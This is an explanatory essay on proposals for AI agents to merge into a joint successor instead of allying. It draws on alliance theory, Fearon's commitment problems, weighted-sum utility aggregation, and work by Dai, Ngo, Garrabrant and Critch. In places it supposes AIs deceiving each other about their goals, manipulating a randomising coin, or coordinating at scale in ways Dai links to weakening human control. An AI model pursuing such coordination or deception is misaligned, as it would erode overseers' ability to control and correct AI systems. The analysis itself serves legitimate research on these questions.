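# Merging AI agents into a joint successor as a substitute for alliance

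## What is the merger proposal, and which alliance problems is it meant to solve?

In a merger of AI agents, two or more AI systems with different goals would build a new system, give it everything they control, and stop acting separately. This joint successor would pursue a combination of its makers' goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea in 2008, and writers on AI risk have since used it to argue that AI systems could unite more firmly than states do. Nobody has observed such a merger. The case for it is theoretical and draws heavily on the economics of firms and on political science research on alliances and wars.

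In a simple example, two AI systems, A and B, each control some factories and computers, and both want territory held by a third party, C. C is stronger than either of them but weaker than the two together. A and B can fight each other, which mostly helps C. They can ally, which means each keeps its own machines and goal, and they promise to help each other against C and divide the winnings. Or they can merge into a single agent that faces C.

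What would that one agent pursue? A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. An agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility is an expected-utility maximiser. Let A's utility be the number of paperclips in the world and B's the number of thumbtacks. The northern half of C's territory can yield 10 paperclips or 4 thumbtacks. The southern half can yield 4 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. Once C is out of the way, some possible results are:

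| What A and B do with the territory | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fight over it (even odds, half the value destroyed) | 3.5 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Take half of each region | 7 | 7 |
| North makes paperclips, south makes thumbtacks | 10 | 10 |
| Everything makes paperclips | 14 | 0 |

The fight is the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. The last two rows are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could improve one party's result without worsening the other's. The first two rows are not, since both parties do better with ten each.

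The simplest combined goal is a weighted sum, w times the number of paperclips plus (1 − w) times the number of thumbtacks. With w at 0.5, a successor gets 5 points from northern paperclips against 2 from northern thumbtacks, and the reverse in the south, so it makes ten paperclips in the north and ten thumbtacks in the south. Raising w to 0.6 doesn't change what it makes. Above 5/7 (about 0.71), southern paperclips also score more than southern thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips and B's goal gets nothing. The weight therefore works more like an exchange rate between the two goals than a share of the winnings.

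But a treaty that gives A the north and B the south also produces ten and ten, so this example doesn't require a merger. The case for merging depends on the treaty failing to hold, and scholars of international relations have spent decades studying how treaties between allies fail.

### How alliances fail

The most obvious failure is abandonment, in which an ally leaves the alliance or does not help when it is obliged to. Its opposite is entrapment, in which an ally drags its partner into an unwanted conflict. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum and argues that a state can reduce one danger only by increasing the other. In the mechanism Peh, Park and Paik (2026) describe, firm support reassures an ally that might otherwise drift away, but can encourage it to behave more aggressively. Restraining the ally lowers this risk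 but gives it a reason to doubt the alliance and leave.

Snyder's main historical case is Europe between 1904 and 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that the tightening bond between Britain, France and Russia was provoking Germany. On Snyder's reading, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to conciliate the Germans. Snyder also points out that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally but less leverage over the adversary than a firm one would. His book *Alliance politics* (1997) later developed this "alliance security dilemma" using 22 episodes of bargaining within alliances.

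Entrapment may be rarer than the theory suggests. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened. But RAND also finds that the United States wrote conditions into its alliances to reduce this risk, which may partly explain the absence of cases. On Snyder's account, such conditions also give an ally more reason to fear abandonment.

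Cheating, in which a party secretly breaks the terms of a deal while appearing to keep them, is harder to see. The background condition is what political scientists call anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, adds that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, that intentions can change quickly, and that potential adversaries have incentives to misrepresent their strength and conceal their aims. International institutions supply rules, but states still choose whether to obey them. Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning that he sees security competition as the permanent condition of world politics. Other schools are more hopeful about institutions, but Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist attack on the liberal institutionalists, notes that they too accept that anarchy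 impedes cooperation. They disagree with realists about how much institutions can do about it.

Firms face a version of this problem even though they can go to court. In October 1999 Dai and the economist Robin Hanson discussed by email whether Intel and Microsoft should merge. Dai (1999), in *Re: Merge Intel & Microsoft*, quotes Hanson's objection that a mere agreement between the two companies would be hard to monitor. Intel could give the computer maker Dell discounts without telling Microsoft, or claim to give discounts that it never gave. Hanson compared this to the pressures that break up cartels. For A and B, the equivalent would be one of them leaving a factory out of its reports.

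The remaining problem begins when the alliance succeeds. An alliance against C gives A and B a reason to cooperate for as long as C is dangerous, and Defense Priorities, a foreign-policy think tank, treats wartime partnerships without a treaty as a class of alliance that ends with the war. The usual example of rivalry after victory is the Soviet Union, which fought Germany alongside Britain and the United States from 1941 to 1945. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the Western powers founded NATO against it in 1949. Victory doesn't always lead to rivalry, since Britain and the United States stayed allies after the same war. But an ally planning ahead has to take the possibility seriously, and may hold back forces during the war to prepare for it.

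### Why a promise is not enough

A and B could foresee all of this and promise not to do it, but the promise may be worthless even when both would like to keep the deal. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and both know this. The standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why rational states fight, since war is destructive and there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred. He thinks two answers hold up best. States have private information about their strength and resolve, with reasons to misstate it, or they cannot commit themselves to the settlement even when they agree about everything else.

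He illustrates the second answer with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated encounters do not help, because strategies such as tit-for-tat work only if the victim survives to retaliate.

Fearon also gives the condition in symbols. Two sides divide a prize worth 1. Let p_f be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, p_s its chance if B attacks first, and c_A and c_B the costs of war to each. If A's share is x, A stays peaceful only if x is greater than p_f − c_A, and B stays peaceful only if x is less than p_s + c_B. Some stable division therefore exists only if

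p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. Striking first gives either side a 70% chance of winning it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each then needs more than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and no split can give both that much. If both attack at once, each expects only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so both would do better with an even split, but neither can rely on the other to keep to it.

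Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common among states. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who exaggerated the value of attacking first did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever anyone offered. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages shrink the set of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle. How much a merger could add depends a good deal on whether AI systems would face larger first-strike advantages than states, which we don't know.

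Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the different kinds of commitment problem have large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power in common. A side that expects to become much stronger cannot bind itself now not to use that strength later, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

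The defeat of a common enemy can easily cause such a shift. If A's forces are closer when C falls, A may take over C's factories and soon be twice as strong as B. B can foresee this before the war begins. Powell also describes another cause of war, which applies even when power is steady. Maintaining enough forces to deter an attack forever may cost more than trying once to eliminate the threat. Two allies who distrust each other also have to keep paying for deterrence.

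A merger would leave nobody to break the promise. In the handover, A and B transfer their assets to the successor and shut down, so neither remains with its own factories and its own reason to cheat. The division of C's territory, which would be a treaty term in an alliance, becomes part of what the successor is built to pursue.

### From "trade or merge?" to "values handshakes"

Dai (2008) made the proposal in *trade or merge?*, a short message sent on 16 July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its consequences. The message begins with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who run a firm have their own interests.

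Dai thought two AIs could merge without the agency costs by creating a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. A manager has to be paid and supervised to serve the owners, but the new AI would have the agreed goal as its own. The original AIs would therefore need to verify only once, during construction, that it would optimise what they had agreed on.

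Dai concluded that, if this is right, any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent that controls everything its members used to control. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt one combined utility function, provided that somebody trustworthy checked that everyone had done so. Dai saw that this process might stop before all of them had combined, because when only two such blocs remain, no third party is left to do the checking.

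Less than two months later, Dai himself raised the first problem with the proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes pairs of agents that could gain from cooperating but would still fail to agree on a successor that maximises a weighted sum.

In 2009 Dai posted a revised version of the proposal on the forum LessWrong. It adapted Tim Freeman's suggestion that one AI could prove to another what code it runs by having itself rebuilt while the other watched. In Dai's version, which he called secure joint construction, both AIs monitor the construction of a new machine, then shut down and hand it their resources. He also replaced his original rule for combining the two agents' beliefs and goals with cooperative game theory, which assumes that parties can enforce agreements and studies which ones they would accept. He reasoned that a merger has to give each AI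 enough incentive to join, which the earlier rule did not ensure.

Dai said explicitly that merging would not help the AIs reach a deal. It was meant to enforce a deal without courts, however they had reached it. Readers who worked through a two-player version concluded that a merger could enforce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. This is a strong result about enforcement, but it leaves the parties with an enormous range of enforceable deals to argue over.

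The idea later became known as a values handshake. LessWrong's reference page, *Values handshakes*, takes its description from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a paperclip-making AI from Earth meets a thumbtack-making AI from Andromeda. Alexander lists reasons for them not to fight. The loser could lose everything, both would divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to arms, the winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and a losing superintelligence might try some unknown scorched-earth tactic. If both agree that the paperclip-making AI would win with 60% probability, they can rewrite themselves into a successor that pursues a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The successor could put each resource to its best use without trading, and a third party that threatened it would face a single agent.

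Alexander's sketch is vivid but rather loose. For instance, a weight of 0.6 does not produce a 60-40 mix; in the example with C's territory, it gave ten of each. Alexander also published the essay on April 1, which gives him plausible deniability, as Issawiki's entry on *The Hour I First Believed* notes. The essay explains the proposal well but is not evidence that the proposal would work.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He now treated merging as one example of a broader ability of AIs to coordinate at lower cost and on a larger scale than humans can. He wrote that this ability seemed likely to him, asked whether readers agreed, and drew consequences from it for the rule of law and for human control over AI systems. The post contains no new argument that merging is feasible.

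### One check against endless policing

All of these versions rest on the idea that an ally with its own goal needs watching for as long as the alliance lasts, whereas a successor needs checking only once. Dai's 2008 message claims, only in a parenthesis, that this check would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. The intuition is reasonable, because an existing AI can show its partner a false copy of its code, while a partner that watches a new machine being built from the first component onwards has seen what went into it.

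Suppose policing an ally takes m units of resources per year, and the agents give each year δ times the weight of the year before, where the discount factor δ is somewhat below 1. Policing forever then takes a discounted total of m/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.95, the total is 20m, so the inspection could take nearly twenty times the resources of a year of policing and still use less overall. As δ approaches 1, meaning the agents care about the distant future almost as much as about next year, that multiple grows without limit.

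This arithmetic leaves out what happens when the check fails. An ally that overlooks a breach still has its own factories and can respond when it finds out, but an agent that has approved a flawed successor, handed over its assets and shut down can do nothing. If the chance of missing a fatal flaw is q and the agent stands to lose V, relying on the inspection adds an expected loss of q times V, and V is very large for an agent handing over everything it has. The one check therefore has to be far more reliable than any single year of policing. Dai's comparison also assumes that the successor keeps its original goal and never needs to create helpers with different goals. If either assumption fails, the agency costs he hoped to escape return.

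Easy verification would not be enough either. A and B need a combined goal that each prefers to going it alone, and Dai's September 2008 examples cast doubt on whether a weighted sum can always supply one. They also need to agree on the weights. Alexander derives his from odds of victory that both AIs know and accept. This assumes that neither has the private information that Fearon counts among the main causes of war. The handover must leave neither side exposed, because if A has given up its factories and B still has its own, B could attack and A could not fight back. Both must also be able to inspect the successor, including the parts the other designed, closely enough to know that it will pursue the agreed goal.

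## Would two rational agents agree to a successor that maximises a weighted sum?

Dai's proposal of July 2008 assumed that the joint successor would maximise a weighted average of its makers' utility functions. There is a good mathematical argument for expecting this, but it has a gap large enough that, in some quite simple cases, one of the two agents would rather fight than merge.

### The case for the weighted sum

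Suppose A and B can list every policy that a successor might follow. Each policy gives each of them some expected utility, so it corresponds to a point on a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other. Suppose they can also choose between policies by lottery. If one policy gives (10, 0) and another gives (0, 10), a fair coin toss between them gives (5, 5), and other odds give the other points on the straight line between the two. The set of achievable points therefore contains the line segment between any two of its members, which makes it convex.

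Now take any Pareto-optimal point P. No achievable point is better than P for both agents, so the region above and to the right of P contains nothing achievable. That region is convex too, and a standard theorem of geometry says that a straight line through P separates it from the achievable set. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region. Its equation must have the form

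w × (A's utility) + (1 − w) × (B's utility) = constant,

with w somewhere from 0 to 1. Every achievable point lies on the line or on the near side of it, so none has a higher weighted sum than P. The reasoning also works in the other direction. If a successor passes up an outcome that both agents would prefer, it can't be maximising a weighted sum with positive weights, since the better outcome would score higher.

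In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion from different premises. He assumed that each member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group's own preferences obey the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant. Roughly, the indifference assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. The group and its members all count a half chance of something as half as good as the thing itself, so this dependence must be linear. Ruling out negative weights requires a further assumption, that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

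Harsanyi's theorem covers every choice the group could face, but it assumes that the group maximises expected utility, which two agents designing a successor have yet to decide. The convexity argument doesn't assume this, but it applies only to one point in one set of options. Neither determines what the weights should be. In a forum discussion of Harsanyi's result, Treutlein points out that it yields only some linear combination of utilities, and that it doesn't directly apply when people have their own subjective probabilities, as A and B might.

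### Dividing 100 units

Let A and B have 100 units of some resource to divide, and let each agent's utility be the square root of what it gets. The first unit is then worth 1, and it takes three more units to add another 1. If A gets x units, the weighted sum is w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x), which is highest when

x/(100 − x) = (w/(1 − w))².

With linear utilities, where every unit is worth the same, the sum is wx + (1 − w)(100 − x). The sum rises with x when w is above 0.5 and falls with x when w is below 0.5.

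| Weight on A's utility (w) | Split with square-root utilities (A/B) | Split with linear utilities (A/B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 31/69 | 0/100 |
| 0.49 | 48/52 | 0/100 |
| 0.50 | 50/50 | any split |
| 0.51 | 52/48 | 100/0 |
| 0.60 | 69/31 | 100/0 |

With square-root utilities, the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto-optimal points) is a quarter circle, because the squares of the two utilities always add up to 100. A tangent line touches a circle at a single point, so each weight gives one split, and a small change in the weight moves the split slightly. An agent that wanted 60 units would ask for a weight of about 0.55.

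With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). A line with any other slope touches it only at one end, so a weight of 0.51 gives A everything. At exactly 0.5, every split gives the same sum. An even split therefore does maximise a weighted sum, as the convexity argument implies, but the argument has a gap because a successor that maximises the sum has no reason to choose an even split over 100/0.

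The all-or-nothing behaviour came from every unit being identical, and the gap is narrower when resources vary. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, both with linear utilities, and they own 100 plots of land. Plot 1 can yield 1 paperclip or 100 thumbtacks, plot 2 can yield 2 or 99, and so on up to plot 100. A successor with w = 0.5 makes 3,775 of each. At 0.51 it switches one plot to paperclips, and at 0.6 it makes 4,230 paperclips and 3,220 thumbtacks.

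### Paperclips and staples

In Dai's counterexample of 7 September 2008, the frontier is flat, and varied resources wouldn't obviously change that. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and the other wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. Only one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a war that devastates them both or adopt the obvious compromise of converting half each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

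If the two AIs build a successor that adds up their utilities, it gets 1 for reaching the paperclip target and 1 for reaching the staple target. It will pursue whichever target it is more likely to reach, however small the difference. If both AIs know the odds beforehand, the one whose target is less likely to be reached will refuse to merge.

For example, suppose the successor would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried and a 94% chance of reaching the staple target, while a war would give each AI a 30% chance. With equal weights, paperclips score 0.475 and staples 0.47, so the successor makes paperclips. The staple AI refuses because it would have no chance of reaching its target, compared with 30% in a war. Changing the weights doesn't help, because once w, the weight on paperclips, falls below about 0.497, the successor makes only staples and the paperclip AI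 refuses instead. No weight guarantees both AIs at least the 30% chance they would have in a war.

A coin toss between the two goals would give them 47.5% and 47%, and both should gladly accept it. But the successor would never have a positive reason to toss the coin. An expected-utility maximiser values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, which can't exceed the utility of the best prize. Such an agent can still like gambling. If its utility is the square of its money, it prefers a coin toss between $0 and $2 to a certain $1, but it can't prefer the toss to a certain $2. To represent what the two AIs want, the successor would have to prefer the toss both to certain paperclips and to certain staples.

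Dai writes that each AI should hold out for a chance of success close to 50%. That makes sense for two equally strong AIs whose war would do little damage, but in general an agent should accept anything better than its disagreement point. With the numbers above, both agents should accept any lottery that picks paperclips with a probability between about 32% and 68%.

Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be unable to agree on a successor that is rational in the textbook sense, yet still be able to agree on an "irrational" one. In his other example, the AIs also refuse a rational successor, this time because their beliefs differ. He suspected that standard decision theory suits individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent a group.

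This is why he turned to cooperative game theory in his 2009 version. In the staple case, it rules out guaranteed paperclips, because the staple AI could do better alone, but allows the coin toss. The successor then carries out an agreed plan, whether or not that plan maximises a weighted sum. But a plan covers only the situations its makers thought of, while a utility function ranks the options in any situation.

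### A lottery before the successor exists

Readers of Dai's example suggested a fix. Both AIs give up their power and toss a coin they both trust, and the builders then construct a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. Each AI gets the chance of success it bargained for, and the finished successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. More generally, bargaining produces a probability distribution over weights, and a single random draw from it sets the successor's weight. For the paperclip and staple AIs, the distribution might be a 50% chance each of w = 1 and w = 0.

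The agents need this only where the frontier is flat. On a curved stretch, each point is the only maximum for its own weight, so a successor with that weight will choose it anyway. A lottery would do harm there. If the agents with square-root utilities tossed a coin for all 100 units, each would have an expected utility of 5, compared with 7.07 from an even split. On a flat stretch, the weight that makes one point optimal makes all the others optimal too, so the successor needs another way to choose among them. If the agents' utilities are linear in their shares of the 100 units, an instruction to split ties evenly would work as well as a coin. In Dai's example, however, the middle of the frontier consists entirely of lotteries.

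One participant in a later discussion accepted that the procedure works but found it unsatisfying, because the AIs, considered together, still prefer a coin toss to either certain result. Their joint preferences therefore still violate expected-utility theory, and the successor doesn't have those preferences. This seems correct as a point about rationality, but it's less clear why A and B should mind, since they want good prospects for their goals and the coin toss provides them.

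The agents could build the successor first and make its goal depend on the coin, so that it values paperclips after heads and staples after tails. This successor would also be an expected-utility maximiser. But with the numbers above, it would expect a utility of 0.95 after heads and 0.94 after tails, so it would have a slight reason to interfere with the coin. The agents would need a coin that it can't influence, such as one somebody has already tossed and covered.

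The AIs can sometimes do without a coin toss if neither knows whose goal will be easier to achieve. Dai's staple AI refuses because it knows that its goal is less likely to succeed. Without that knowledge, each AI might give itself an even chance of being on the winning side, and a plain sum would satisfy both. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives insurance as the classic example of such a deal, since a homeowner can't buy it after lightning has struck the house. But each AI then has an incentive to study the successor's design and back out if it learns that it would lose. A coin toss avoids this problem because neither AI can work out the result in advance.

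### Alice, Bob and the cake

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued that a weighted sum is a poor model of a merged agent even when its makers are perfect expected-utility maximisers. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake. A successor that gives one of them more weight gives that person all the cake. With equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so even a tiny incentive could lead it to give all of Alice's cake to Bob. They could toss a coin to decide who gets more weight, but the loser would then gain nothing from keeping the agreement and have a strong incentive to renege.

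Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that nothing in the merged agent respects Alice's and Bob's interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but no choice of weights or lottery over weights adds that value. He thinks this is especially risky because real agents can't consider every possible situation in advance.

The previous section's example of C's territory shows the danger. With w at 0.5, the successor makes ten paperclips in the north and ten thumbtacks in the south. Suppose it later invents a process that raises the south's potential paperclip output from 4 to 11. Paperclips in the south now score 5.5 and thumbtacks 5, so the successor switches the whole south to paperclips, and B's thumbtacks fall from ten to zero.

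One reply to Ngo was that he hadn't really imagined what linear utility is like. An agent with linear utility doesn't mind getting nothing half the time if it gets slightly more than double the rest of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob both have linear utility in cakes and their successor has a budget of 100. A cake costs 1 to supply to one of them and 2 to supply to the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If the successor splits the budget evenly, each gets either 50 cakes or 25, an average of 37.5. If it weights them equally and maximises the sum, it spends everything on whoever is cheaper to supply, so each gets 100 cakes half the time, an average of 50. Both should therefore prefer the second successor, even though it looks unfair. If Alice and Bob had diminishing returns instead, maximising a sum with bargained weights would give a reasonable split anyway.

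Ngo agreed, but said that the approach breaks down quickly once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would have reasons to deceive each other about how hard they are to supply. Either would want to defect on realising that no more cake was coming. An outsider could also exploit the successor's indifference. For example, an ally of Alice's could divert Bob's resources to her by offering the successor cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them.

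Another commenter put the convexity argument to Ngo. Any sensible merger should reach the Pareto frontier, and a merger that does so produces an expected-utility maximiser, though the agents may have to toss a coin first if the frontier is flat. The commenter expected realistic agents, who care about more than one cake, to have curved frontiers and so not to need the coin toss. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. Spouses who each control some decisions will sometimes act inconsistently, which puts them below the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes account of the other's wishes, but the other spouse would have to trust the dictator to keep doing so. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for much the same reason.

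Dai pointed out that with secure joint construction neither side would have to trust the other as dictator. Ngo accepted this only for agents whose code contains an explicit utility function, which leaves out uninterpretable neural networks. He also thought an agent could cheat by claiming, for example, that it gets very angry without cake, and then changing itself during the joint construction to make this true. Dai suggested that the parties could bargain over each agent's real goals, worked out from records of its training. Ngo doubted that an agent could reliably work out the goals of an equally intelligent agent, which could put as much intelligence into deceiving it.

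### Coalitional agency

Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that continue to compete and cooperate inside it. Alice and Bob would bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over a utility function. They would look for a procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each of them does best by following it. In the best-known example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece, which gives two linear agents half each without either reporting a utility function. Alice and Bob could also vote, or each take sole responsibility for one type of decision. In Ngo's fuller sketch, the members combine their predictions through a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values.

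The appeal is that both sides keep some control in situations they didn't foresee. Ngo admits that procedures of this kind are hard to design and reason about, and he calls his own work on them vague and tentative. Another drawback for a merger is that a successor with Alice and Bob still active inside it looks rather like a very close alliance, and it would need rules that hold up when they disagree. Dai wanted a successor with one goal so that nobody would have to police it after it was built.

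A critic also thought that such coalitions would be unstable, because the members might choose a leader at random and end up as an ordinary maximiser. Ngo objected that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. This is true for the agents with square-root utilities, who would each get an expected utility of 5 instead of 7.07. But for linear agents dividing a fixed stock and for Dai's two AIs, choosing a leader at random is already Pareto optimal.

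### Giving up the independence axiom

Ngo draws on the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who rejects part of expected-utility theory. *Risk*, a chapter of a decision-theory textbook, lists five axioms behind the theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity, independence and reduction. Of these, independence rules out a preference for Dai's coin toss. *On The Independence Axiom*, a later post, compares the axiom to Euclid's disputed axiom about parallel lines and attributes an enormous share of the theory's structure to independence.

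Under the axiom, for any lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability p above 0 and below 1, an agent prefers Y to X if and only if it prefers "Z with probability p, otherwise Y" to "Z with probability p, otherwise X". Adding the same chance of Z to both options can't change their ranking. So a successor that is indifferent between paperclips and staples must also be indifferent between getting paperclips for sure and tossing a coin to decide between paperclips and staples.

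Garrabrant's counterexample involves a married couple, also named Alice and Bob. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would love to move there, and Alice likes the idea about as much as moving to Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob does so well in the 80% of cases where he gets it. The chance of California has reversed their ranking of Atlanta and Boston, which violates independence.

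In the simplest case of two equally important parties, Garrabrant's rule multiplies their expected utilities instead of adding them. Suppose Bob's utilities are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.8 for Boston and 1 for California, and Alice's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Without California, Boston scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and Atlanta scores 0.12, so the rule picks Boston. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta as the fallback gives Bob 0.84 and Alice 0.36, a product of about 0.30. Boston as the fallback gives them 0.96 and 0.30, a product of about 0.29, so the rule picks Atlanta. For Dai's AIs, making paperclips for certain scores 0.95 × 0 = 0 and the coin toss scores 0.475 × 0.47, or about 0.22, so a successor that followed this rule would choose the coin toss.

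The standard defence of independence is that a trader can exploit anyone who violates it. Once the job has fallen through, the trader offers the couple Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny, and they supposedly pay, because they prefer Boston when California isn't available. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they are keeping to a policy they chose before the news and still give weight to the possible worlds in which Bob got the job. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more broadly that the conclusions of such arguments aren't theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. The doubtful assumption here is that the couple decides afresh after each piece of news. Some philosophers also question expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses several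 rivals that their proponents offer as accounts of how people ought to choose.

Some readers thought the couple should still maximise a weighted sum. They argued that if Bob can compensate Alice for moving to Boston, an insurance deal could leave both better off than Atlanta would. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximise a sum if they can freely transfer utility at a fixed rate, but said he had chosen a decision too big for compensation to work. Another reader kept the axiom by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "Atlanta after losing the job offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" can have different utilities. This is much like writing the coin into the successor's goal, and it suggests that the couple could build a conventional maximiser that does what they want, as long as they know in advance which facts should matter.

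### Which objections survive if commitments bind

The merger proposal assumes that the parties can bind themselves, which makes some of these objections much weaker. If both agents hand over their assets before the coin toss, the loser can't renege because it no longer controls any assets. Unless the successor is already running when somebody uncovers the coin, something neutral has to hold the assets until it exists. A successor bound to the couple's fallback plan would also ignore the trader's offer.

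The fairness objection is also weaker than it seems. If Alice maximises expected utility and her utility is linear in cake, she will accept a lopsided successor that gives her more cake on average. If she cares how equal the final shares are, that preference belongs in her utility function and so enters the weighted sum. The exception is an agent that cares whether the procedure is fair, because a utility function over final shares can't express that preference.

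Binding both agents to the successor doesn't prevent a tiny gain in the total from causing a large loss for one of them. Suppose Alice and Bob's successor weights them equally and is about to split 100 cakes evenly, when an outsider offers one extra cake if Alice gets them all. The successor accepts, because 101 is more than 100, and Bob loses his 50 cakes. His commitment makes this worse because he can't leave. Alice and Bob could instead bind the successor to even splits, but it would then have to split the budget evenly in the earlier example too, giving each of them 37.5 cakes on average instead of 50.

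Ngo's point about unforeseen situations seems to me the hardest to answer.

 

A and B can judge a weight only by the outcomes they expect it to produce. If B thought a breakthrough in thumbtacks was as likely as one in paperclips, the fixed weight was a reasonable gamble. If neither agent had considered inventions, B gave up its factories without knowing what it would get for them. Allies could renegotiate after the invention, and so could the members of one of Ngo's coalitions, but B no longer exists to object. How much B could lose depends heavily on the shape of the utility functions. With square-root utilities and equal weights, the successor would respond to the same invention by moving only about a tenth of the south to paperclips, and it would still make about nine of the original ten thumbtacks.

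## What should the successor believe when its makers disagree about facts?

In Dai's other example from September 2008, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is because they started with different priors (the probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence).

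If the two AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 it gets from keeping the money. If they merge, the successor averages their beliefs. When each AI gives the other's guess almost no chance, the successor gives each guess about a 45% chance, expects about 1.35 from a try, and keeps the money. Even if each AI put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, the average would be only 50% and a try would be worth 1.5. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

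The example depends on each AI caring only about its own gains and losses. If they wanted the same things and shared the contents, two tries would spend dollars worth 4 for an expected return of 2.7, and both should welcome a successor that stopped them.

### Shifting the weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a Pareto-optimal successor does when its makers' beliefs differ. In his model, A and B choose a policy that specifies what the successor will do after every possible series of observations. They know each other's beliefs, and neither wants to revise its own any further.

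The proof starts with the convexity argument from the previous section, which still works when A judges each policy by A's beliefs and B judges it by B's. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

w × (A's expected utility by A's beliefs) + (1 − w) × (B's expected utility by B's beliefs)

for some w from 0 to 1.

Critch then imagines a hidden coin. With probability w it lands heads, which means that the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts. Otherwise the world works as B believes and only B's utility counts. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that couldn't see this coin would give every policy exactly the score above, so it would choose the same policy. But it would also learn about the coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, after observations o, its probabilities for heads and tails are in the ratio

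w × P_A(o) : (1 − w) × P_B(o),

where P_A(o) and P_B(o) are the probabilities that A and B had given to those observations. These are the successor's new weights. It goes on judging A's interests by A's beliefs and B's interests by B's, with both sets of beliefs updated on what it has seen.

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and an event occurs to which A had given a probability of 0.9 and B 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. If the event doesn't occur, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, so the weights become 0.125 for A and 0.875 for B. Both sides should like this arrangement beforehand, because each expects its own weight to rise to about 0.69 on average.

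When A and B agree about every probability, the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. When they disagree, fixed weights can leave both worse off. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Giving the whole cake to whoever is right has an expected utility of 27 for each, compared with 20 for an even split. A robot with fixed weights can't do this. It gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. With shifting weights, seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

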